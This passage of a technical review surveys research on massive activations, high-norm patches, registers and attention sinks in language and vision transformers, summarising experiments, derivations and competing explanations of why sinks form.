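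On a rival account, which doesn't involve attention, very large activations protect a network against small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found such activations in image classifiers that have no attention, including a simple feed-forward network trained on handwritten digits. Many units in these networks output zero until their input crosses a threshold. A very large activation can push every unit's input far from its threshold, so a small change to the image no longer switches units on or off.

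Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare cut the share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack from 59.4 to 2.0 percent. Accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 63.5 to 26.0 percent, so general damage to the model may explain part of the lost robustness. It is also unclear whether this is the same phenomenon as massive activations, because a classifier without tokens has only one row of activations per input and so can't have a value that is huge at the first token and ordinary elsewhere.

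### High-norm patches in image models

Research on image models independently reached a similar finding. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why attention maps from DINOv2, an image model from Meta, had bright spots in empty parts of the background. In the largest version, most patches had hidden states with a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37 percent were above 150. These high-norm patches closely resembled their neighbors, so the model could discard their content and lose little information. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

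Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers to see what information the patches contained. From an ordinary patch's hidden state, a classifier could identify the patch's position 41.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for a high-norm patch. For labeling the whole image, the order was reversed:

| Token given to the classifier | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
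| Class token, which summarizes the image | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| High-norm patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |

They concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. To give the model another place to do this, they added extra learned tokens, called registers, during training and discarded the registers' output. The high-norm patches disappeared, ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 percent, and the success rate of a method that locates objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, though they generally used four.

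*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed much of this, with some qualifications. It also found high-norm patches in small models, and that bright spots in an attention map don't always coincide with them. High-norm patches were about 10 to 18 points better than ordinary ones for classifying images in three standard vision transformers, but worse in PVT, a model that merges patches as it goes (63.5 compared with 69.3 percent).

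### Do registers store information or act as biases?

Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed that registers are biases too. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations occurred in only one of the four registers, which received most of the class token's attention. To test whether the registers carry information about the image, they replaced all of them, after every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, going from 81.9 to 81.7 percent in the smallest of four models and staying at 87.0 percent in the largest.

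The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Training a classifier on a register shows what information the register contains, while holding the register fixed shows whether the rest of the model needs that information. A register can absorb a summary of the image through attention while the other tokens mainly use its large, constant values. Baxevanakis and colleagues provide some support for this. When they added the registers to a classifier that already had the class token and the average patch, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points, so the information in the registers was probably redundant.

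The evidence favors the bias account for classification. It is weaker for tasks such as outlining objects, because the test with fixed registers measured only ImageNet accuracy.

### Adding registers without training

Retraining a large image model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed how to add one without retraining. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they found that a few feed-forward units are highly active at exactly the patches that become high-norm. They added an empty token, copied each of these units' highest activation to it, and set the units to zero at all other tokens. The high norms moved to the new token, which did not happen when they used randomly chosen units.

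In DINOv2, this raised the success rate for locating objects from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent of a model trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3 percent. The added token also contained information about the image, since a classifier given only this token labeled 84.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly.

Jiang and colleagues test the bias account more directly in their appendix. Setting the responsible units to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. They then gave every attention head a fixed extra key and value, using the added token's averages over 1,000 images. This restored accuracy to 71.3 percent, with no high-norm tokens in any layer. Constants could therefore replace the outliers on this task, even in a model that had learned to rely on them.

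Training with such constants from the start has been less successful. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes Meta's next image model, compares registers with an explicit attention bias at 7 billion parameters. Registers removed the high norms from the patches, but the explicit bias left some in place. The apparent conflict with the GPT-2 result comes from the different standards of the two studies. An image model only needs the extreme values moved out of the patches and into a register, whereas the GPT-2 experiment required them to disappear entirely.

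*DINOv3* also gives evidence that outlier features and massive activations are separate. After registers dealt with the high-norm patches, a few feature dimensions were still very large across all patches and images, and they grew with depth and training time. Removing these dimensions from the trained model made little difference, unlike in *LLM.int8()*, but penalizing them during training hurt performance.

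### Measurements that one token can dominate

Extreme tokens can also distort studies of what models represent. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens, the first has values of 2,557 and −1,507, and the values of all the others have a root mean square of 0.5. The first token's squared length is then about twice that of all the other tokens combined. Any method that minimizes squared error over the whole text will mainly fit that token. Such methods include principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, and sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild hidden states from a few features.

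Fahradyan and colleagues describe an example from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. In the middle layers of language models, a common measure of how varied the hidden states are drops sharply, as if the model were compressing the text. Massive activations cause this drop by making one token's direction dominate the measure.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. That is enough for GPT-2, but LLaMA2-7B also requires leaving out the first period or line break, and in image models the affected patches vary from image to image. For outlier features, which affect every token, *DINOv3* recommends rescaling each dimension before using the hidden states.

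Attention maps need a different fix because the extreme tokens attract attention inside the model. Jiang and colleagues added an untrained register to the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's average benchmark score stayed at 46.2, and its attention maps showed more clearly which part of the picture an answer depended on.

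## How a massive activation is made, and whether attention sinks need it

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found the layer where massive activations appear but did not explain which computation in that layer produces them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the values through the network in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (listed by ICML as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*). They then trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether attention sinks depend on massive activations.

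### One block adds the value and another cancels it

They counted attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers make 64 blocks. Even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that add massive activations | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
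| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In all six models, feed-forward blocks add the massive activations. The blocks that follow contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected dimensions, until one or more blocks near the end of the model cancel the activations by outputting nearly the same values with the opposite sign. Attention blocks contribute to this cancellation, and in Qwen3-14B a single attention block does all of it.

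*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had described the same process in LLaMA2-13B, starting from the matrix that turns the last hidden state into next-token scores. This matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, and Cancedda called the 5 percent it amplifies least "dark". Block 8 adds a very long vector to the first token that lies almost entirely in these dark directions. The last few layers erase this vector and replace it with the model's prediction for the next token.

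Removing the dark directions from every token's hidden state sharply raised the model's loss. To find out which tokens were responsible, Cancedda instead swapped each token's dark part with that of the token at the same position in another text. All the texts began with the same start marker, so the swap did not change the first token, and the loss no longer rose sharply. The sharp rise returned when Cancedda removed the dark part from the first token alone. The model tolerated the removal of many more directions when the dark ones were kept. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 then raised perplexity only from about 12 to about 15.5.

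### How a feed-forward block squares its input

Llama and Qwen models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, in which every hidden unit computes two numbers from the normalized input h and multiplies them. Unit i has a gate vector gᵢ, an "up" vector uᵢ and an output weight dₖᵢ for each feature dimension k:

outputₖ = Σᵢ dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ · h) · (uᵢ · h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

SiLU returns almost x for large positive numbers and almost zero for large negative ones. In block 4 of LLaMA2-7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that it barely changes the gate values of tokens that are about to develop massive activations. Replacing SiLU(x) with x gives

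outputₖ ≈ Σᵢ dₖᵢ (gᵢ · h)(uᵢ · h) = hᵀUₖh, where Uₖ = Σᵢ dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

This is a quadratic form, so doubling h would quadruple the output. Only the symmetric part of the matrix matters, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a strength called its eigenvalue. In the dimensions that develop massive activations, one eigenvalue λₖ is far larger than all the others. If s is the corresponding direction, as a vector of length 1, then

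outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, once its learned gains have been moved into the weights. The product s · h is therefore √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, and

outputₖ ≈ λₖ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the published derivation has λₖ · √d · cos θ instead, which does not follow from the line before it.

Suppose λₖ is 0.7 and d is 4,096. An input whose cosine similarity with s is 0.95 produces 0.7 · 4,096 · 0.9025, or about 2,590. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, the output is about 29. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages about 0.7. The same weights can therefore produce a massive activation at one token and ordinary values at nearly all the others.

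The formula also explains why massive activations appear together and in fixed proportions. The affected dimensions have almost the same direction s, so a token well aligned with s produces massive activations in all of them, and the ratio between any two is λ₁/λ₂ regardless of the angle θ. Because cos²θ is never negative, the sign of each dimension's activation doesn't change.

Massive activations can form without SwiGLU, however. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other feed-forward blocks, or with none. Activations reached 3,369 in a model with an older design that lacks the multiplication, compared with 3,818 with SwiGLU. They reached 688 in a model with a single linear layer in each feed-forward block, and 637 in one with only attention blocks. The last two models built up their large values gradually over several layers.

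### The weights responsible

In LLaMA2-7B, a few hidden units produce most of the effect. Their gate and up vectors are nearly parallel, so multiplying the two results amounts to squaring one of them, and some of their output weights are unusually large. Shangwen Sun and colleagues connect this with the "super weights" that Yu and colleagues described in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), single weights that can induce massive activations. If one unit supplies nearly all of Uₖ, deleting its output weight dₖᵢ removes the massive activation in dimension k from every text, which would explain how a single weight could have such a large effect.

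Training only such weights is apparently not a good way to teach a model something new. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that training the 100 to 8,192 largest of them, with everything else frozen, didn't work.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Siquan Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified one of the units in LLaMA2-7B as number 7890 in the second layer. Its gate and up vectors are exceptionally long. Most of its output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for dimension 2533, where the second-largest massive activation occurs.

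Which dimensions become massive seems arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in the random seed. The three dimensions with the largest activations at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, those three dimensions were the largest by about training step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so.

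### A single layer, or a single coordinate?

Two other accounts from 2026 locate the cause somewhat differently. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations of Qwen3-4B to layer 7 and attributed them to both the feed-forward block and the RMSNorm just before it. The RMSNorm's learned gains enlarge the first token's vector much more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

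This is compatible with the quadratic formula. Shangwen Sun and colleagues had moved the RMSNorm gains into the gate and up vectors, which is mathematically equivalent, so their λₖ already includes the effect of RMSNorm. But not every model produces massive activations in a single layer. Qwen2.5-7B has two blocks that add them, and in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues found that these activations build up in several stages in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B.

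In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that SiLU barely changes its input. They compared the first token's gate values before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and length ratio would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
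| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption roughly holds only in LLaMA2-7B, the model that Shangwen Sun and colleagues analyzed in most detail. The figures rule it out for the block as a whole in the two Qwen-based models. But the figures cover thousands of units, and the massive activation comes from only a few, which SiLU could leave nearly unchanged while switching off many others.

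The alternative derivation by Mao and colleagues points the same way. Suppose coordinate i of the normalized input has a large positive value x. The gate value of unit j is then about x · gⱼᵢ, which SiLU passes on if it is positive and sets to almost zero if it is negative. Writing dⱼ for the vector of unit j's output weights,

output ≈ x² · Σ (gⱼᵢ > 0) gⱼᵢuⱼᵢdⱼ

The output is still quadratic, which is the main point of both accounts. The new derivation is more general because it drops the units with negative gate values. It also replaces the direction s with a single coordinate.

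In LLaMA3.2-1B this coordinate is dimension 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. The team also fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. The output had massive activations when the largest entry was in dimension 894, but not when it was in dimension 0 or 1742.

A further experiment suggests that this coordinate doesn't control everything. Mao and colleagues overwrote dimension 894 at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values of −2.5 or more, including 0 and 1, which are ordinary for this dimension. It fell, to about 0.46, only at −7.5 and below. A strongly negative value can therefore prevent the sink, but a large positive one doesn't seem necessary, so other coordinates probably help to start the process.

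### Why the first token sets it off

Almost any token can develop a massive activation when it comes first in a text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. In all seven models they tested, more than 98 percent of tokens developed massive activations when placed first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

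The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head whatever the scores are. The attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map:

attention(h₁) = W₁h₁ + W₂h₁ + … , with one fixed matrix per head

According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, this map turns the first token toward the direction s, and the feed-forward block then produces the massive activation. This doesn't fully explain the alignment, because a fixed map won't generally send 32,000 different words in the same direction. Training must have shaped the map to do so.

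Siquan Li and colleagues tested the role of self-attention by blocking token 10 in LLaMA2-7B from attending to any earlier token. Token 10 became a new attention sink, so a token that attends only to itself evidently doesn't have to be first in the text to become one.

They attribute this to averaging. A later token receives a weighted average of many value vectors, and averages vary less than individual vectors do. If a head attends equally to 100 tokens with independent values, its output has a tenth of the spread of a single value vector. The first token has nothing to average, so its attention output stands out.

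To check this, they enlarged the deviation of token 10's attention output from the average output. This also turned the token into a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. The result roughly matches the quadratic formula, since the normalized vector has a fixed length and its angle to s matters. They also trained models that normalize each head's output separately, which removes the first token's larger spread. In these models, attention to the first token dropped and training converged faster.

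Periods and line breaks can behave like the first token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's learned gains, so they come out of the early normalization layers unusually large. In many heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, and the attention block acts almost like a fixed linear map, as it does for the first token.

### From a huge value to a fixed key

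After normalization, the first token's two massive values in LLaMA2-7B are about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value is only about 0.01. If wⱼ is the part of a head's key matrix that multiplies dimension j, and the large values are in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the token's key is

k ≈ 55 · w₁₄₁₅ − 32 · w₂₅₃₃

The normalized vector has a length of 64, of which the other 4,094 entries together account for only 0.7, so the key is almost the same for every token with massive activations, in every text. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of these tokens differ before block 4 but have a cosine similarity close to 1 after it.

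Normalized values level off once a few raw values dominate, so larger massive activations would hardly change the key. The size of these activations and the strength of the sinks can therefore vary separately. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay in one of their 7-billion-parameter models, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent.

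A fixed key gives a head a reliable target. If the head learns queries that lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, the token becomes a sink in that head. Otherwise, attention depends on the words as usual. Shangwen Sun and colleagues illustrate this with plots of only one head of each kind, which is weak evidence, but their training experiments give better support. A head should be able to separate the sink's key from the rest more easily when its keys have more dimensions. Raising the number of dimensions from 8 to 128 increased the sink ratio from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. When they reduced the number of heads to keep the total size constant, the ratio still rose from 11.0 to 46.0 percent.

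### Removing the values from trained models

If this chain is right, preventing the massive activation in a trained model should also remove the sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did this in LLaMA3-8B by deleting what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token. The token's hidden state then stayed at most about twice as long as the others, instead of growing to roughly 100 times their length. The share of heads with a sink at that token is normally 85 to 100 percent in the middle layers, but it fell to zero in every layer.

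They argue that massive activations cause the sinks and also the drop in the measured variety of the hidden states. For the second claim they proved a bound. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the combined squared length of all the others. The share of the total that lies along the single strongest direction is at least

(M/R + α) / (M/R + 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other vectors point along the first token's direction. For a first token with massive values of 2,557 and −1,507, and 1,000 other tokens with values around 0.5, M/R is about 8.6, so the share is at least 89 percent even if α is zero.

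The effect on sinks also differs between models. Hengyu Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed the three dimensions with the largest values at zero or at their median, after every layer and at every token:

| Model | Attention to the first token, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% |

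In LLaMA3-8B, the sink nearly disappeared, while each token's attention to itself and to the previous token barely changed. In the other two models the sink survived, even though the intervention severely damaged the predictions of all three. Li links the difference to architecture, because LLaMA3 uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. That explanation is tentative, with only three models and eight texts tested, but the results show that sinks in some trained models don't depend on the models' few largest values.

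Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, object more generally that deleting a massive activation changes the hidden state's direction as well as its length, and attention heads respond mainly to the direction. If a sink disappears after the deletion, it may have depended on the particular direction the model had learned to recognize rather than on the large value itself.

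### Models trained without one or the other

Retraining avoids this problem, because a model that can't form massive activations can learn another way to produce sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the recipe at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which at least one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

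| 7-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Trained only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
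| Trained only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm after each block, so no block can add an extremely large value to the hidden state in one step. In the QKNorm version, the input normalization applies only to the queries and keys. The largest activation fell to 92, too small to count as massive under the 2024 definition, yet the sink ratio dropped by only four points and the predictions were as good as before. Dynamic Tanh, which does not normalize across the whole vector, gave the highest sink ratio. Attention sinks can therefore form without massive activations, even in a fairly large model.

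The last three rows seem to show the opposite separation, with sinks becoming rare while massive activations grew up to eleven times larger. These models read the whole text but were trained only on their predictions at later positions. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction, by letting a head that needs only nearby words put its remaining attention on the first token instead of on distant words.

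This half of the evidence is weaker because the sink ratio was measured on texts of 64 tokens, and the three models had never been trained to predict anything at those positions. Their heads may behave differently at position 2,000, where attention sinks could still be common. Measuring the ratio at the positions used in training would settle this. The experiment does show that massive activations can coexist with few sinks in short texts, so a massive activation doesn't automatically create a sink.

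The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how long the models trained. The stated budget is 100 billion tokens, but the appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which would be 10 billion.

The retraining results are consistent with those of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. LLaMA3-8B learned to identify its sink by a few huge values, so deleting them removes the sink. A model trained without such values learns to identify the first token in some other way. Similarly, a trained BERT model depended on its outlier dimensions, but BERT could learn its tasks without them. Massive activations are thus a common but not necessary way for pre-norm models to form attention sinks.

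### Why the two usually occur together

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, another ICML 2026 paper, proposes that attention sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, and that massive activations complement this by limiting how much the sink token mixes with the rest. In this account, sinks reduce mixing because attention that goes to the first token doesn't go to ordinary tokens.

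The second job follows from the normalization step. A massive activation makes the first token's value vector nearly constant and allows it to be small. Otherwise, the vector would contain information about the first word, and dozens of heads would copy that information into every later token. If preventing this is the main benefit, a model with a harmless value vector at the sink shouldn't need the massive activation. The paper's intervention supports this, since removing the sink token's value vector could restore the sinks even after massive activations were completely suppressed.

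Chen and Yao propose that the influence runs the other way, from sinks to massive activations, during training. The gradient that reaches the first token's value vector is a sum over all later tokens,

gradient at v₁ = Σₜ aₜ₁gₜ

where aₜ₁ is token t's attention to the first token and gₜ is the gradient at that token's attention output. A sink therefore collects gradients from the entire text. RMSNorm scales gradients down in proportion to the size of its input. A first token with a root mean square of 46 receives a gradient about 90 times weaker than it would at 0.5. On this account, the hidden state grows because its size protects the token from excessive updates.

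To test the idea, Chen and Yao trained models with about 100 million and 300 million parameters that multiply each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C). This factor is close to 1 for long vectors and close to 0 for short ones, such as the first token's, so it weakens the gradient mostly at the sink. The sinks remained, but the first token's hidden state became much less extreme.

The result fits both their account and the one based on mixing. The factor shrinks the sink's value vector in the forward computation too, so the model no longer needs a massive activation to make that vector small. Weakening the gradient without changing the forward computation would distinguish the two explanations.

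McClendon and colleagues measured the gradient effect more directly by zeroing large dimensions of the sink token one at a time. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the root mean square of the whole vector, as Chen and Yao predict, but zeroing the largest dimension reduced the root mean square by only about 5 percent. Protection from gradients could therefore explain why the vector is long, but not why so much of its length is in one or two dimensions.

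They also found that weight decay limits the growth. When they continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near its peak, its typical activations kept growing without weight decay and shrank with it. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ here is the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling the weight decay would roughly halve the peak.

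## Why models learn attention sinks

Massive activations help many models form attention sinks, but models trained without them also develop sinks, so sinks probably have a use of their own. Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the softmax forces heads to put unneeded attention somewhere. Later papers developed this idea into more specific explanations. Most describe how a sink helps a single head, but one proposes a benefit to the whole network, where sinks may keep the tokens' hidden states from blending together. Researchers have also studied experimentally how a model recognizes the first token.

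### An extra key for unneeded attention

Gu and colleagues measured attention sinks with the sink ratio, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of the attention on average. They used texts of 64 tokens, where evenly spread attention would give the first token about 0.07. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so ratios are comparable only when the texts are the same length.

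By this measure, even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has sinks. Gu and colleagues also trained Llama-style models with 60 million parameters to see when sinks appear. The sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew stronger. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, and models trained on too little text didn't develop them. A text's content matters little unless it repeats a single token, and the ratio was about the same across 17 kinds of text.

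"When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models" concludes that the first token works as a key bias, an extra key that absorbs attention and contributes almost nothing to the output. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key vector is short, but it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which is enough to give it high attention scores. In a small model where each head had an extra learned key with an all-zero value, 73 percent of heads used that key as a sink. Only 18 percent of heads used the first token as a sink in the ordinary model, which suggests that the first token was not absorbing all the attention that heads didn't need.

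They then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector and increased its length. At length 5, the share of heads using the extra key fell to 44 percent. At length 20, it was under 2 percent, and 26 percent of heads used the first token instead. Heads are evidently less likely to use a sink that adds a large fixed vector.

The last set of experiments tested the softmax. Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on its own score, so all the weights can be small at once. Dividing these weights by their sum makes each one depend on the other tokens' scores again, as in softmax.

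| Attention | Parameters | Validation loss | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60M | 3.73 | 18.2% |
| Sigmoid | 60M | 3.70 | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 60M | 3.74 | 30.2% |
| Softmax | 1B | 3.07 | 45.1% |
| Sigmoid | 1B | 3.10 | 2.5% |

The second and third rows differ only in the division, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that normalization causes the sinks. The sigmoid models without the division had no massive activations either. They predicted text about as well as the softmax models, so a model of this size doesn't need sinks if its heads can output less.

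### Heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others

If a sink stores unneeded attention, a head should use it only when the head has nothing to contribute. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) introduces a task, Bigram-Backcopy, that makes these cases easy to identify. The task uses an alphabet of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities based on adjacent letters in Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one before that "t", "e" or space, so "ht" is followed by "h".

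A feed-forward block can predict what follows an ordinary character without attention, because the probabilities depend only on the current character. At a trigger character, the model must copy the previous character, which requires attending to it. A transformer with one layer and one head learned to split the task this way. Its head attended to the previous position at the three trigger characters and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the smallest value vector in the text. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

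Guo and colleagues attribute the sink's growth to a feedback loop they call mutual reinforcement. Any attention that an ordinary character gives to other characters adds noise to a prediction that is already good, so training moves attention toward the token with the smallest value vector. Once that token receives most of the attention, its value vector affects nearly every prediction, so training shrinks the vector further, which makes the token an even better sink.

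They proved a version of this for a simplified model in which the feed-forward block is already perfect. With the start token's value held small and constant, its score α grows with training time t as

α ≈ ½ ln t

Ten times more training therefore adds only about 1.15 to the score. This supports part of Bondarenko and colleagues' hypothesis, which holds that the softmax never stops pushing scores apart. Under plain gradient descent, however, the push weakens quickly. In the actual one-layer model, trained with Adam, the score followed the logarithmic curve from about step 1,000 to step 10,000, then grew faster before leveling off. The proof doesn't explain why the score ends up large, since the simplified model's loss has equally good minima where the score is small.

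Replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalize the rest, removed the sink without hurting accuracy. In a three-layer version trained with Adam, the start token's hidden state also became very large. With SGD, the hidden state stayed at an ordinary size but the sinks remained, another case of sinks occurring without massive activations.

The evidence from real models is narrower. In LLaMA2-7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that attends to many different tokens in GitHub code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Deleting its output raised the loss considerably on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia. They report similar behavior in many other heads, though this one has the clearest trigger.

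Saved versions of OLMo-7B from different points in its training show the pattern that the feedback loop predicts. In layer 24, attention to the first token and the period rose to over 90 percent early on, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. However, this result comes from one short input and mostly one layer, and the paper describes the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo as inconclusive. The correlation between the two changes also doesn't show that each drives the other.

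### Keeping the tokens' hidden states apart

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) explains attention sinks as a way to limit how much attention mixes tokens together. Attention averages tokens, and repeated averaging makes them alike. Suppose every layer adds the average of all hidden states to each token. The differences between tokens stay the same size, but the part they share doubles with each layer. After ten layers, the differences relative to the shared part are only 1/1,024 of what they were at the start. If each token instead gives 90 percent of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero, the shared part grows by only 10 percent per layer, and after ten layers the relative differences are still 39 percent of what they were.

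The paper calls this problem over-mixing and derives a bound on how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ Cᴸ · Σ (over all routes from i to j) of the product of the attention weights along the route

Attention sinks may limit how much a change to one token affects later tokens. An upper bound on this effect depends on C, the most that any layer can amplify a change, and on the attention weights along the routes between tokens. Attention given to a sink is taken away from all the routes that carry information, which lowers the bound. The first token is a good place for a sink because it can't attend to later tokens, so no route from one later token to another passes through it. However, lowering an upper bound doesn't prove that the effect itself is smaller, and the bound ignores how a change to a token alters the attention weights.

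Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' hidden states. It spread much further when they left out the start marker, which normally serves as the sink. But leaving out the marker may also damage the model in other ways, and a damaged model might respond erratically to any change. In their own small models, trained with a start marker always in first place, removing the marker lowered the sink ratio from 91 percent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

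The account predicts that longer texts and larger models need stronger sinks. To test the prediction about length, the team trained models with 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens in total for each. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and the ratio rose with length until it leveled off, while the validation losses stayed similar. This confirms the prediction, but the no-op account predicts the same thing, because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens that a head can use a sink to ignore. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, whose models lost their sinks when trained only on late positions, also thought that sinks help heads ignore distant words.

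For model size, Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models using a stricter threshold of 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The trend is clear in the Llama family but not in general. Of the five families Gu and colleagues measured, only Pythia had more sinks in its larger models. The three Llama models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth, and a model with 16 times as many heads may have more idle heads on a given text. Training models of different depths with the same number of heads would be a better test.

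### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments leave open whether sinks are necessary or training merely happens to find solutions that have them. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one kind of task, every solution has sinks. Each input begins with a start token, and one later token is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero. The task is an idealized version of what two attention heads do in real models. Guo and colleagues found one in LLaMA2-7B, and Barbero and colleagues studied the other in Gemma 7B, where it responds to a preceding apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker.

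For any small ε and δ, the one-layer theorem gives an error level η. If a softmax model's worst error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every token other than the trigger puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start token.

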